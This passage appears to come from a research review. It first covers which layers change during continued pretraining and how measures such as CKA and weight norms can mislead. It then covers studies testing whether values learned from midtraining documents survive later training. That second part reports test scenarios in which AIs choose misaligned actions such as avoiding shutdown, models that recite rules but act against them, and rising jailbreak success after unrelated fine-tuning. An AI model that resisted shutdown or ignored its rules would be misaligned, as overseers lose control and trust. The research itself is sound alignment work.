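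The paper reports that removing the duplication step caused the largest drop. For the smaller Qwen3, however, that variant's scores are identical to the LoRA baseline's on all five benchmarks. Two different methods are very unlikely to match so exactly, so one set of scores is probably a copying error, and that comparison is best left aside.

ADEPT is also a weaker argument against depth than it first seems. In the Qwen3 models, general importance was highest in the early layers and declined towards the output, so the method will tend to duplicate later layers. This is close to the opposite of what Wu and colleagues recommend for the same model family, which is to train the early half and freeze the late half. ADEPT has the better evidence, since its models outperformed their own base models. But it leaves the original layers unchanged, so it can't show where they would have changed in an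 ordinary run. A layer may also be very important to the base model and still have to change for a new subject, as the early layers did in the French medical experiment.

### Code training and the final layer

Code has unfamiliar token patterns and strict syntax, so one might expect much of the adaptation to happen in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues midtrained Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on code, then used linear CKA to compare the internal representations of four versions of each: the base model, the midtrained model, and both of these after fine-tuning on 5,000 Python examples. They used programming problems and ordinary web pages as probe texts.

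The clearest difference was that the midtrained models' final layer shifted less during fine-tuning. Even so, the two fine-tuned versions of each model ended up highly similar. Both effects were weaker when the probe texts were web pages.

The similar end states are consistent with midtraining having already made part of the final layer's adjustment, but that can't be the whole benefit of midtraining. In the 410-million-parameter models, the loss on held-out Python was 1.971 with midtraining and 2.151 without. If the two versions represent code so similarly, some of what makes the midtrained one better at predicting code must not show up in CKA.

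The experiment is weaker evidence about continued pretraining from a finished base model. The code entered the mix about a tenth of the way through pretraining, so a difference between the base and midtrained models at some layer could have arisen at any point in the remaining nine tenths. The comparison before and after fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, but it measures change during the supervised stage.

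### The middle layers of chat models

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the representation changes most from one layer to the next at around layers 8–14 and very little after layer 15. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the location of such shifts predicts which layers matter in later fine-tuning, whatever data is used.

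Researchers fine-tuned five chat or instruction models on five datasets each, including general instructions, school mathematics and yes-or-no questions. They then restored small groups of neighbouring layers to their earlier weights and called a layer critical if restoring its group raised the loss sharply. Within each model, the ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87.

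To find the turning points, they used CKA to compare each layer with its neighbours inside the same untouched model, rather than the more usual comparison of one layer before and after training. A low score means that the representation changes quickly at that depth. These scores predicted the critical layers well. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the correlation between similarity and the rise in loss was between −0.84 and −0.88 on every dataset, meaning that lower similarity went with a larger rise.

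For the base version of Llama-2-7B, the correlation was between −0.31 and +0.15, too weak to be useful. Continued pretraining normally starts from a base model, so the prediction fails in the only tested case that resembles continued pretraining. Perhaps the pattern forms only when a model becomes an assistant, and later fine-tuning then adjusts the layers that the earlier fine-tuning set up. The paper also describes the critical layers as those that fine-tuning modifies most, but the swapping test measures how much the loss depends on a layer's changes, and a small change can have a large effect on the loss.

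### Change during the original pretraining

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tracked Pythia-410M over its 143,000 training steps. The middle layers changed most, while the earliest layers settled quickly and then changed little. The researchers link this to the idea that early layers mainly assemble tokens into words and other basic units, a job that a model can learn early and that needs little revision later.

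One of their main measures is prompt entropy, which describes how widely the token vectors of a single text spread out at a given layer. If Z is the matrix of these vectors, one takes the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, divides them by their sum to get proportions pᵢ, and computes

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy S is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and log 4, or about 1.39, if they spread equally over four perpendicular directions. In the middle layers, S fell steadily during training, which suggests that these layers learned to compress the text.

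A layer can reorganise what it encodes without changing its entropy, so entropy can miss changes that CKA would detect. In the earlier example of recipes and contracts, the regrouping lowered CKA to 0.47 but left the entropy unchanged because the eigenvalues stayed the same.

Continued pretraining also starts from trained weights rather than random ones, so the slow compression that Skean and colleagues observed in the middle layers may be largely finished by the time it begins. Their result makes it plausible that the middle layers can keep adapting after the early ones have stabilized, but it doesn't show that they do so on new text.

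They also compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math, which was further pretrained on mathematics and then fine-tuned on worked solutions. The mathematics model kept higher entropy over the length of a text. The researchers attribute this to the worked solutions, but the extra pretraining could equally be responsible. The comparison also tracks entropy across positions in the text, not across layers.

### Routing between experts

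In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces its single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Training can therefore change both the weights and which of them a text passes through. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of OLMoE on 35 billion tokens in seven languages. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token in each layer. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how differently the languages used the experts. During training, these differences fell slightly in the earliest layer, stayed about the same in the middle layers and grew mainly in the final layers. Routing in the middle layers may still have changed, because all the languages could have moved to new experts together. Text in languages other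 than English did come to use a wider range of experts. Measuring only weight change could miss this kind of reorganisation, since a small change in a router can send a token to experts it never used before.

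## Why the measurements disagree, and whether a large change marks an important layer

The evidence for the four views comes from different measurements, models and texts. Chen and colleagues ranked matrices by how far their weights had moved, Billa compared activations, and Wu and colleagues compared exam scores. These methods could each rank the layers of the same model differently, so the views conflict less than they seem to.

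### Changed activations in unchanged layers

Suppose a developer continues pretraining a model but freezes every block and trains only the embeddings. The weight change in each block is zero, but the activations still change at every layer because each block receives a different input vector and adds its output to that vector.

The recipes and contracts from the earlier CKA example show how misleading this may be. Each text again has a topic coordinate and a language coordinate. Before training, the topic coordinate is 4 or −4 and the language coordinate is 1 or −1. Training the embeddings doubles the language coordinate to 2 or −2. Three frozen blocks follow, and each doubles the language coordinate by adding it to the residual stream again.

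| Position | Topic and language before training | Topic and language after training | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | ±4, ±1 | ±4, ±2 | 0.017 |
| After block 1 | ±4, ±2 | ±4, ±4 | 0.143 |
| After block 2 | ±4, ±4 | ±4, ±8 | 0.143 |
| After block 3 | ±4, ±8 | ±4, ±16 | 0.017 |

After block 1, for instance, CKA is (4²·4² + 2²·4²) / √((4⁴ + 2⁴)(4⁴ + 4⁴)) = 320/373, or about 0.857. In both models, topic separates the texts most at the embeddings, and language separates them most after block 3. The two models differ much only between these points. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that training had changed the middle of the network, when it had changed only the embeddings.

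Owodunni and Kumar came close to this case when they trained only Llama's first and last layers and its token tables. The model's Spanish got much worse, even though none of the weights between those two layers changed.

A weight change with a large norm can also leave a matrix's output unchanged. A matrix W turns an input x into Wx, so adding ΔW to W changes the output by ΔW·x. This is zero if ΔW acts only on directions in which the layer's inputs have no component.

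A local measure separates a layer's own change from the changes it inherits. Call the old and new versions of one block f and g, its old inputs H and its new inputs H′. The change in the block's output is then

g(H′) − f(H) = [g(H) − f(H)] + [g(H′) − g(H)].

The first bracket contains the effect of the block's new weights on the old inputs. The second contains the changes that arrive from lower layers. To measure the first, one feeds the old activations to both versions of the block and computes

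local change = ‖g(H) − f(H)‖ / ‖f(H) − H‖,

where f(H) − H is what the old block added to the stream. In the embedding-only example, the local change is zero for all three blocks. There is no need to correct for rotation, because both versions start from the same vectors.

This measure shares a weakness with layer swapping. The new block learned to work with the new inputs and may behave oddly on the old ones. Feeding the new inputs, H′, to both versions gives a second measurement, and a large gap between the two would suggest that the block had adapted to changes below it. Measuring inside a block doesn't isolate that block's own change. Kornblith and colleagues reported similarity separately for activations inside the blocks of an image network and for those after the residual addition. Activations inside a block exclude the vector that bypasses it, but the block's input can still differ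 between the models.

The profiles that Billa measured are cumulative, and so is the raw divergence that Touchent and de la Clergerie found after training on French medical text. Such profiles should rise somewhat towards the output even when every block changes equally. If each block added an unrelated change of the same size, the total would grow with the square root of depth, so it would be twice as large after 16 blocks as after 4. But accumulation can't explain GPT-2's jump at the last layer, which is much too abrupt for square-root growth. It also can't explain why Zhao and colleagues found that attention weights changed more in later layers after fine-tuning, because a layer's weights don't include changes from the layers below. Larger updates near the output may explain part of that rise, although the results of the equal-step control differed between models.

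### Large matrices have large norms

Chen and colleagues' Tibetan result shows how much the size of a matrix can affect a ranking. Qwen2.5-3B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers, so its embedding matrix has about 311 million entries (Hugging Face, *Qwen2.5-3B / config.json*). A gate projection is 2,048 × 11,008, so it has about 22.5 million.

If every entry in a matrix with N entries moves by the same amount δ, then ‖ΔW‖ = δ√N. The embedding norm is then larger than the gate projection's by a factor of

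√(151,936 / 11,008) ≈ 3.7,

since the 2,048 cancels out. With δ = 0.001, the norms would be 17.6 and 4.7. The largest change that Chen and colleagues report after continued pretraining is 28.6, which works out at 0.0016 per entry if it belongs to the embeddings. A gate projection with a norm above 7.7 would have changed more per entry than that.

The same arithmetic explains most of the gap between the largest change and the median one, because the 435 components include many short vectors. The documentation for PaddleNLP, a software library, reproduces the model's description and lists biases for the query, key and value matrices in attention. Each of the 36 blocks therefore contains seven matrices, three bias vectors and two normalisation vectors, which makes 432 components across all blocks. The other three are the embeddings, the output head and a final normalisation vector.

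Suppose again that every entry in the model moved equally. The median component by size would be a key or value matrix, which has only 2,048 × 256 entries, and the embedding norm would be 24 times the median. The observed ratio was 32, so the headline contrast is only slightly stronger than a uniform change would produce.

The count also confirms that the tied matrix appears twice, because the total is 435 only if the embeddings and the output head are counted separately.

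Dividing by the original norm, as in the relative weight change, removes the advantage of large matrices, but it also makes the result depend on when in pretraining the new run starts. In Borodin and colleagues' OLMo models, the norms of the weight matrices peaked at around 100 billion tokens of pretraining and then fell. The same ΔW would therefore count as a smaller relative change at that point than later.

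For the embeddings, even the relative change can be misleading, because training affects the rows unevenly. Tibetan text uses only a small part of a multilingual vocabulary. In an untied model, the embedding row of a token that never appears in the text gets no gradient, so only weight decay (a slight shrinking of weights at each step) can change it. Suppose all rows start with the same norm, 5% of them each change by 20% of that norm, and the rest stay fixed. The relative change of the whole matrix is then √0.05 × 20%, or about 4.5%, but the input vectors for text made up of those tokens have changed by 20%.

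Rows for unused tokens still change in a tied model like this one, because each training step slightly lowers the output score of every wrong token, and AdamW can enlarge a small but consistent gradient. Reporting the change separately for frequent, rare and absent tokens would help. Without that, or at least a relative norm, the Tibetan numbers show that the shared table moved, but not that it moved more than expected for its size.

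### Probe texts, averages and seeds

Activation measures avoid the problem of matrix size, but their results depend on the texts the researcher feeds in. Billa's 290 probes were mathematical and relational statements, while the training text came from Wikipedia. He checked the effect of this choice on BERT-base by switching to 290 Wikipedia sentences. The slope fell from 0.265 to 0.207 after masked training and rose from 1.164 to 1.290 after training on next-sentence prediction. The order of the five objectives stayed the same, but the slopes changed enough that a difference of 0.05 between two papers with different probes means little.

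Averaging over tokens loses more information. Billa takes the mean of all the token vectors in a probe. If one token in a 20-token sentence moves by 10 units, the mean moves by 0.5, and if two tokens move equally far in opposite directions, their changes cancel out in the mean. This could matter for specialised text, where a few technical terms may account for most of what the model has to learn.

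Small probe sets also tend to make CKA too high. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a comparison of image models, found that most versions of CKA stabilized only at about 10,000 images. If two models produced unrelated random vectors with D dimensions for n texts, linear CKA would be about D/(D + n). With 768 dimensions, that is 0.73 for 290 texts and 0.07 for 10,000. Real activations vary mainly in far fewer directions, so the inflation will usually be smaller. But it may differ between layers, which would distort the depth profile as well as the overall level.

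Few studies have a seed baseline for each layer. Billa repeated some of his runs with three seeds, but only for BERT-base and Pythia-160m. With each model's original objective, the slope varied little between seeds: it was 0.269 ± 0.008 for BERT-base and 0.133 ± 0.007 for Pythia-160m. This check is weaker than the seed-noise control in the French medical experiment, because runs with similar slopes can still end up equally far from the base model in different directions. If two runs are each 0.2 from the base in perpendicular directions, they are about 0.28 apart, further from each other than either is from the base.

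### Changing CKA without changing what the network does

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can collapse when hardly anything has happened. They copied a set of activations, left a fraction ρ of the points in place and moved all the others together in one direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

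ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of the points left in place‖² / (mean of ‖x‖² over all points) · √d,

where d is an estimate of how many directions the activations effectively use.

For a single outlier among 290 texts, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/289. If the outlier was originally of typical length and d is 10, CKA falls towards √10/289, or about 0.01, even though the other 289 texts have kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. The result is the same whether the one text moves or all the others move together, because CKA subtracts the mean first.

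They then tried this on a small image classifier. They moved part of the data in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes, and CKA fell to nearly 0 while a linear classifier still sorted over 90% of the images correctly. In another experiment, they retrained the network to keep its outputs while producing a chosen map of CKA values between its layers. They could make all the layers look alike, or make the map form a picture of a Christmas tree, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%.

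A high similarity score can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between the networks was fairly high in the early layers, even though their filters looked drastically different. Early layers are still close to the input, and all three networks received the same images, so some of the similarity probably came from the images. Shared inputs could also partly explain why studies of language models report small changes in early layers.

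These are image networks, and the researchers manipulated them deliberately. They say they don't want to discredit CKA, and that some of the troublesome changes may not arise in many applications. They advise using several measures, as Billa did. His Procrustes and CKA slopes always had the same sign, but the two measures disagreed about how concentrated the change was in both GPT-2 and OPT-125m. In OPT-125m after next-token training, the last layer accounted for 100% of the change by CKA and about 56% by Procrustes distance. We can be fairly confident that change rises towards the output in OPT-125m, but we can't conclude that the other layers stayed the same.

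### Size and importance

Even a perfect measure of change wouldn't show which changes matter. For a small change ΔW, the effect on the loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ ‖gradient‖ · ‖ΔW‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. Take a late layer that moves by 5 units, with a gradient of 0.1 and a cosine of −0.2. It lowers the loss by 0.1. A middle layer that moves by only 1 unit, with a gradient of 0.5 and a cosine of −0.8, lowers it by 0.4.

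Several earlier results fit this. Freezing the early layers removed most of the benefit of the French medical detour, even though raw divergence was larger in the higher layers. Tran and colleagues could swap half of an adapted model's parameters with almost no loss. In one OLMo model, restoring all the attention heads to their old weights did not harm its performance on mathematics.

A large change can also be damage. Goerttler and Obermayer pretrained small image networks and then fine-tuned them on partly or completely random labels. The more random the labels were, the more the representations changed. With completely random labels, the networks lost useful structure, only memorised the labels, and ended up closer to their untrained starting state than to the pretrained one.

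*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison between the size of weight changes and their benefit. The researchers fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters to produce 1,070 models, using ten English datasets that included general instructions, code and mathematics. Some runs trained all the weights and others used LoRA. For each depth, the researchers correlated the size of the weight change with the model's overall gain in accuracy on a range of benchmarks.

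The weights moved most in the upper layers, as they did in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. But the correlation between weight movement and accuracy gains was highest at a relative depth of about 0.6, or around layer 19 in a 32-layer model. The pattern held across base models.

The layers that move most are less predictive of success. This is possible because a correlation depends on how a quantity varies between models, not on its average size. Suppose three fine-tuned models gain 1, 2 and 3 points, while their middle layers move by 1, 2 and 3 units and their late layers by 10, 12 and 10. The middle layers' movement correlates perfectly with the gains, while the late layers' movement has zero correlation with them despite being larger. Late layers might behave like this in practice if every dataset forces them to adjust to the format of the answers, whether or not the model improves.

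Harada and colleagues suggest that updates in the middle layers give the model more room to represent its input. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the training texts at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. Fine-tuning hardly affected this dimension in the lower half of the network, but it rose sharply from a depth of 0.6 and stayed high through to the output. The rise starts near the depth where the correlation peaks, which is consistent with their explanation. However, changes in earlier layers also affect the activations of later ones, so the higher dimension in the last layers may come from the middle ones.

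None of this shows that changing the middle layers causes the gains. In the same paper, models gained more from datasets they could already predict well, so a dataset's familiarity might cause both the gains and the pattern of change. Training only the middle layers, as Harada and colleagues propose, would be a good test. Zhao and colleagues got good results from adapters in a single inner segment, which makes it more plausible that the middle layers play a causal role, at least in supervised fine-tuning.

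The size of a layer's change is some guide to its importance. Billa placed adapters in the layers of Mamba that had changed most, and in five of six comparisons they did better than adapters in random layers. For next-token training the difference was tiny, with a loss of 1.178 against 1.180 for random layers, and adapters in every layer reached 1.148. On BERT's masked objective, random placement did better. He suggests that choosing layers by size of change helps most when the change is highly concentrated, as it is in Mamba's last layer.

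### What each study measured

The table lists the main results. The first five rows show how much something changed (Harada and colleagues also looked at gains), and the others mostly show what the model could do when particular layers changed or stayed fixed.

| Study | New data | Model | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tibetan text | Qwen2.5-3B | Absolute weight change | Token table, then MLPs in layers 21–23 |
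| Borodin and colleagues | Mathematics, code, instructions, web text | OLMo 2, 1–13B | Weight change by head and layer | A few heads; MLPs in later layers |
| Harada and colleagues | English fine-tuning data | 12 models, about 7B | Weight change and its correlation with gains | Late layers move most; gains track depth 0.6 |
| Billa | Wikipedia sentences | 15 models, up to 6.9B | Procrustes distance and CKA | Towards the output |
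| Runwal and colleagues | Web text, mathematics, code, science | 7 models, 3–24B | CKA | Output layer; otherwise varies |
| Touchent and de la Clergerie | French medical text | Encoder, 150M | CKA relative to seed noise; freezing | Layers 0–7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Chinese web text | Qwen3-0.6B | Exam scores after freezing half | Early half |
| Salim and colleagues | Javanese and Sundanese instructions | Llama 2 7B | Scores after training chosen layers | Both ends |
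| Ahuja and Blevins | Text in 32 languages | Gemma-3-4B | Scores after restoring layers | Late layers for producing language; middle changes harm comprehension |

Most of these answers are compatible. The token table can have the largest absolute weight change while the activations change most near the output, and the early layers can still be necessary. Even the findings of Wu and colleagues and Salim and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. The Chinese exams test comprehension, which in Llama depended on the layers near the input. The late layers became essential when the model had to write Javanese, and multiple-choice exams don't require writing.

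Borodin and colleagues found that many singular vectors rotated during continued pretraining. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that the leading singular vectors stayed closely aligned after fine-tuning, while lower-ranked ones were less aligned. Both findings can hold if the vectors that rotate lie mostly below the leading ones, in the narrow peaks where singular values are nearly equal.

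The approach of Wu and colleagues differs from the ADEPT method in which layers of Qwen3 to train. It is still unclear which choice is better, because their experiments don't compare the two approaches on equal terms.

Larger changes in the middle layers went with larger gains in Harada and colleagues' models, but changes to these layers harmed reading comprehension in Gemma. Perhaps changing these layers can strongly help or harm performance, and a short run on familiar English instructions improves them while billions of tokens in 32 languages disturb them. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied the data and the type of training separately in one model.

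It is also unclear whether attention or the MLPs matter more, partly because the measures favour different components. Absolute norms favour the MLPs, whose matrices are larger. Rotation of singular vectors favours attention, because the narrow peaks that Borodin and colleagues found were in the attention heads, while the MLPs kept a smoother distribution of singular values. But the swapping experiments also disagree. Replacing attention hurt the language-adapted models of Tran and colleagues but not the OLMo model's mathematics. This difference may come from the training text or the model family. Training one base model on each kind of text and restoring its original attention weights both times would help separate these explanations.

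## How well values learned from continuation data last

Weight and activation measurements can't establish how deeply a model has absorbed a value, because a large change in a layer doesn't prove that the layer matters. A more direct test is to train a model on value-laden documents, train it on something else, and then check whether it still behaves as the documents describe. Four studies from 2026 did this and reached different conclusions, partly because their tests measured different things.

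A model knows a value if it can state it or answer questions about it. It acts on the value if its choices follow it, even when another option looks attractive. It keeps the value if its choices still follow it after further training. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

### Knowing a rule without following it

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a test that distinguishes what a model knows from how it acts. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow the Charter, a code that favours, for example, a qualified crew with fewer voyages that year, and another described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew, a motive the researchers call Coin.

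The researchers first trained all the weights of a base model on 1 million to 1 billion tokens, mixing the documents 1:1 with replay data. They then trained it on ordinary instructions and answers so it could act as an assistant. Finally, they used LoRA to train it on 8,192 example assignments. In the standard version of this stage, the Charter and Coin always pick the same crew, so the examples teach the task without revealing the motive.

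In each test assignment, the two motives would lead to different choices of crew. The table shows the percentage of these assignments in which each model chose the Charter's crew. The last column comes from runs in which 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) showed a clerk going against the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew.

| Model | Midtraining text | Before the examples | After ambiguous examples | After 2% Coin examples |
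|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Unrelated, 50M tokens | 7 | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter, 50M | 38 | 65 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Unrelated, 190M | 20 | 43 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter, 190M | 42 | 75 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated, 190M | 16 | 37 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter, 190M | 33 | 90 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter, 1B | 38 | 89 | 17 |

The "before" column understates what the models had learned, because many of their answers were unreadable at that point. The next column is the fairer test of midtraining, and it shows a large effect from the Charter documents. GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time after midtraining on them, compared with 37% after midtraining on unrelated text.

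The 164 conflicting examples removed nearly all of that effect. Using about five times as many midtraining tokens raised the remaining Charter rate only from 13% to 17%. Midtraining on Coin documents had a slightly more durable effect. A GLM model midtrained on them chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous examples. When 2% of the examples favoured the Charter, it still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 38% for the Charter's crew.

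This test is arguably unfair to midtraining. The ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so the 164 others contain all the evidence in the last stage about which motive the trainers want, and a model that follows them is learning what it was shown. Baines and colleagues also tried a balanced mix, in which 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured Coin and the rest were ambiguous. This mix gave no overall reason to prefer either motive, so the midtrained one should have decided the outcome, but most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared.

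The models retained the Charter's content. The GLM model that chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time did about as well on a quiz about the Charter's clauses as the one that did so 13% of the time. The two also recited the Charter's criteria to a similar extent when asked how they would choose a crew, and were about equally likely to say they would put rules before profit. Someone who tested them only by talking to them would have concluded that they had the same values.

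Reinforcement learning produced a similar split in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The researchers midtrained the base model and added the resulting weight change to the public chat version. After supervised training on ambiguous examples, the Charter model chose the Charter's crew 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points and both models preferred Coin. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted Charter phrases that it had seen only in midtraining, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It isn't clear whether the model had lost some of the rules or retained them without applying them.

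Other evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Baines and colleagues cite an OpenAI study, *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?* (Korbak et al., 2026), in which the effects tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning. They also cite an Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), in which effects could persist through reinforcement learning.

The Charter is closer to an office procedure than to a value such as honesty. Its clauses compare voyage counts and registry ranks, which have little connection to anything else in a model's training. Values that ordinary text discusses constantly might be harder to override. Most of the results also come from a single training run per condition.

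### Documents early or late

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. They also gave some models synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses either the aligned or the misaligned action.

One group of models was trained on these documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the text, or some 5.5 billion tokens. Another group was trained on about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only. A third group received the same 500 million after midtraining, in a short continued pretraining run that also contained 500 million tokens of replay data.

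All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and held out another 1,503 to test whether the effect would generalise.

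The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-training figures come from tests with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the closest match to the wording used for the base models.

| Synthetic documents | Base, matched questions | Base, held-out | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
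| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 19.9 |
| Aligned AI, after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 46.8 | 41.3 |
| Misaligned AI, after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

In the base models, documents given late in training had the stronger effect, even though the late groups received less than a tenth as many. Post-training weakened this pattern. On the matched questions, the short continued pretraining run had lowered the misaligned rate by 43.8 points compared with no documents, and 26.6 points of that reduction remained after post-training. Documents given throughout had lowered it by 35.5 points, and 28.6 remained. The late documents lost about two fifths of their effect, compared with about one fifth for those given throughout, but the final scores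 were close.

The two late groups differ after post-training, at 20.2% and 14.4%, but the difference may be due to chance because it is less than twice the standard error across question wordings and each condition has only one training run.

Post-training reversed the effect of misaligned documents given throughout: the resulting model chose the misaligned action less often than the model that had seen no synthetic documents (26.8% compared with 41.0%). Early text can therefore have a lasting influence that doesn't always push behaviour in the direction the text describes. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Models given the same kind of documents late were still slightly worse than the baseline.

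The test measures what a model knows about AI behavior more than how the model itself is inclined to act. Tice and colleagues designed the multiple-choice questions to show how a model predicts that an AI assistant would behave. A model trained on thousands of documents about AIs accepting shutdown can predict this well without being inclined to accept shutdown itself during a long task. The researchers acknowledge that their models are too weak for such tasks. Post-training also did little to counter what the models learned from the documents, because its safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests, not about deception or power-seeking.

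In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came to a less favourable view of late training. They added first-person reflections to about a tenth of their pretraining documents. Each reflection comments on the preceding text in the voice of the future assistant and refers to a written constitution of values. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

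One model received the reflections from the start of pretraining, and another received them only in midtraining, when the researchers showed it the same documents again and computed the loss on the reflections alone. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens over all of pretraining, but in a different order. The larger pair had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

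On a hard set of questions about the constitution, the early model scored 14 points higher than the midtraining-only model. It also chose the risky option 19 points less often in moral dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted. The late reflections gave no benefit on these dilemmas compared with ordinary pretraining. They did work well against jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into helping with harmful requests), where the late model did at least as well as the early one.

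The early advantage was smaller in a pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, about 7 points on the hard questions and 4 on the dilemmas. It is hard to say how the advantage would change in much larger models, because there are only two scales to compare and they differ in both model size and data.

Timing may not fully explain why the late reflections were weak. In another experiment at the smaller scale, the researchers included reflections from the start but removed the loss on the harmful documents. Constitution scores fell almost to the level of ordinary pretraining. Reflections may work best when the model learns to predict a document and its reflection together, which the midtraining-only model never did. A run that computed the loss on both during midtraining would test this.

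The two studies also differ in how closely their training documents match the test questions. The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues describe AIs making the kind of choice posed in the test questions, with about 2,800 documents for each matched question. The reflections of Minder and colleagues comment on ordinary web pages, so a model has to generalise much further to apply them to a dilemma. Documents added late in training may be enough to teach choices like those they describe, while broader changes in priorities may need longer exposure. The results fit this explanation, but neither study varied the type of document and the timing together.

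Even the early reflections improved choices in the dilemmas only when post-training used answers written in the same reflective voice. Post-training on ordinary answers to the same prompts didn't improve them. Minder and colleagues call this step persona binding, meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining.

### Later training on other subjects

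Developers who train a finished model further usually do not mean to change its values, but *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that the training will damage them. As Tice and colleagues summarise it, a model resists further training and reverts to tendencies it learned in pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity. The effect seems to grow with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

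The explanation is based on data compression. A language model's loss on a text corresponds to the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions, so training makes the model better at compressing its training data. Pretraining data usually outweighs alignment data by orders of magnitude. When later training disturbs the weights, compression of the smaller dataset worsens proportionally far more. The behaviour learned from the alignment data then fades, and the pretrained behaviour returns.

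This account gives no clear reason to expect values learned in continued pretraining to last. The documents look like pretraining text, but the mechanism depends on the amount of data, not its format. Tice and colleagues' late documents total 500 million tokens, compared with 550 billion tokens of other text, a ratio of about 1 to 1,100. By this reasoning, values learned from them should be nearly as fragile as values learned from the same amount of fine-tuning data.

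Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity by training their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Elasticity should have moved the models' misalignment rates back towards those from the end of pretraining, but the rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. The multiple-choice questions may have helped keep the rates steady, since the test uses the same format, but this is still fairly good evidence that a large amount of harmless training need not undo such values. They also found that training on documents about aligned AI didn't protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly unsafe examples makes a model misbehave more broadly.

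Minder and colleagues found more damage after less training. When they trained their finished models on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text, every model became worse at following the constitution and at the dilemmas. The models that had received reflections from the start still scored higher than the others. All the models became much easier to jailbreak, and the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training brought the rate back to about 2% and restored most of the value scores. A small amount of replay data therefore seems to protect values from forgetting, too.

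The shortest later training had the largest effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct compassion towards animals by training it with LoRA on roughly 2,500 documents that associate caring about animals with good results and competent AI. They trained a comparison model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers, then trained both models on unrelated instructions. Another language model graded both models' answers to 26 open questions about animal welfare, and the table shows the scores in per cent.

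| Value training | Before unrelated training | After 2,500 samples | After 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8 | 47.9 | 52.2 |
| Questions and answers | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.7 |

The documents lost most of their advantage after 2,500 unrelated samples, and after 5,000 the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper claims in its list of contributions that the effect survives later fine-tuning, but its abstract and results show the advantage disappearing.

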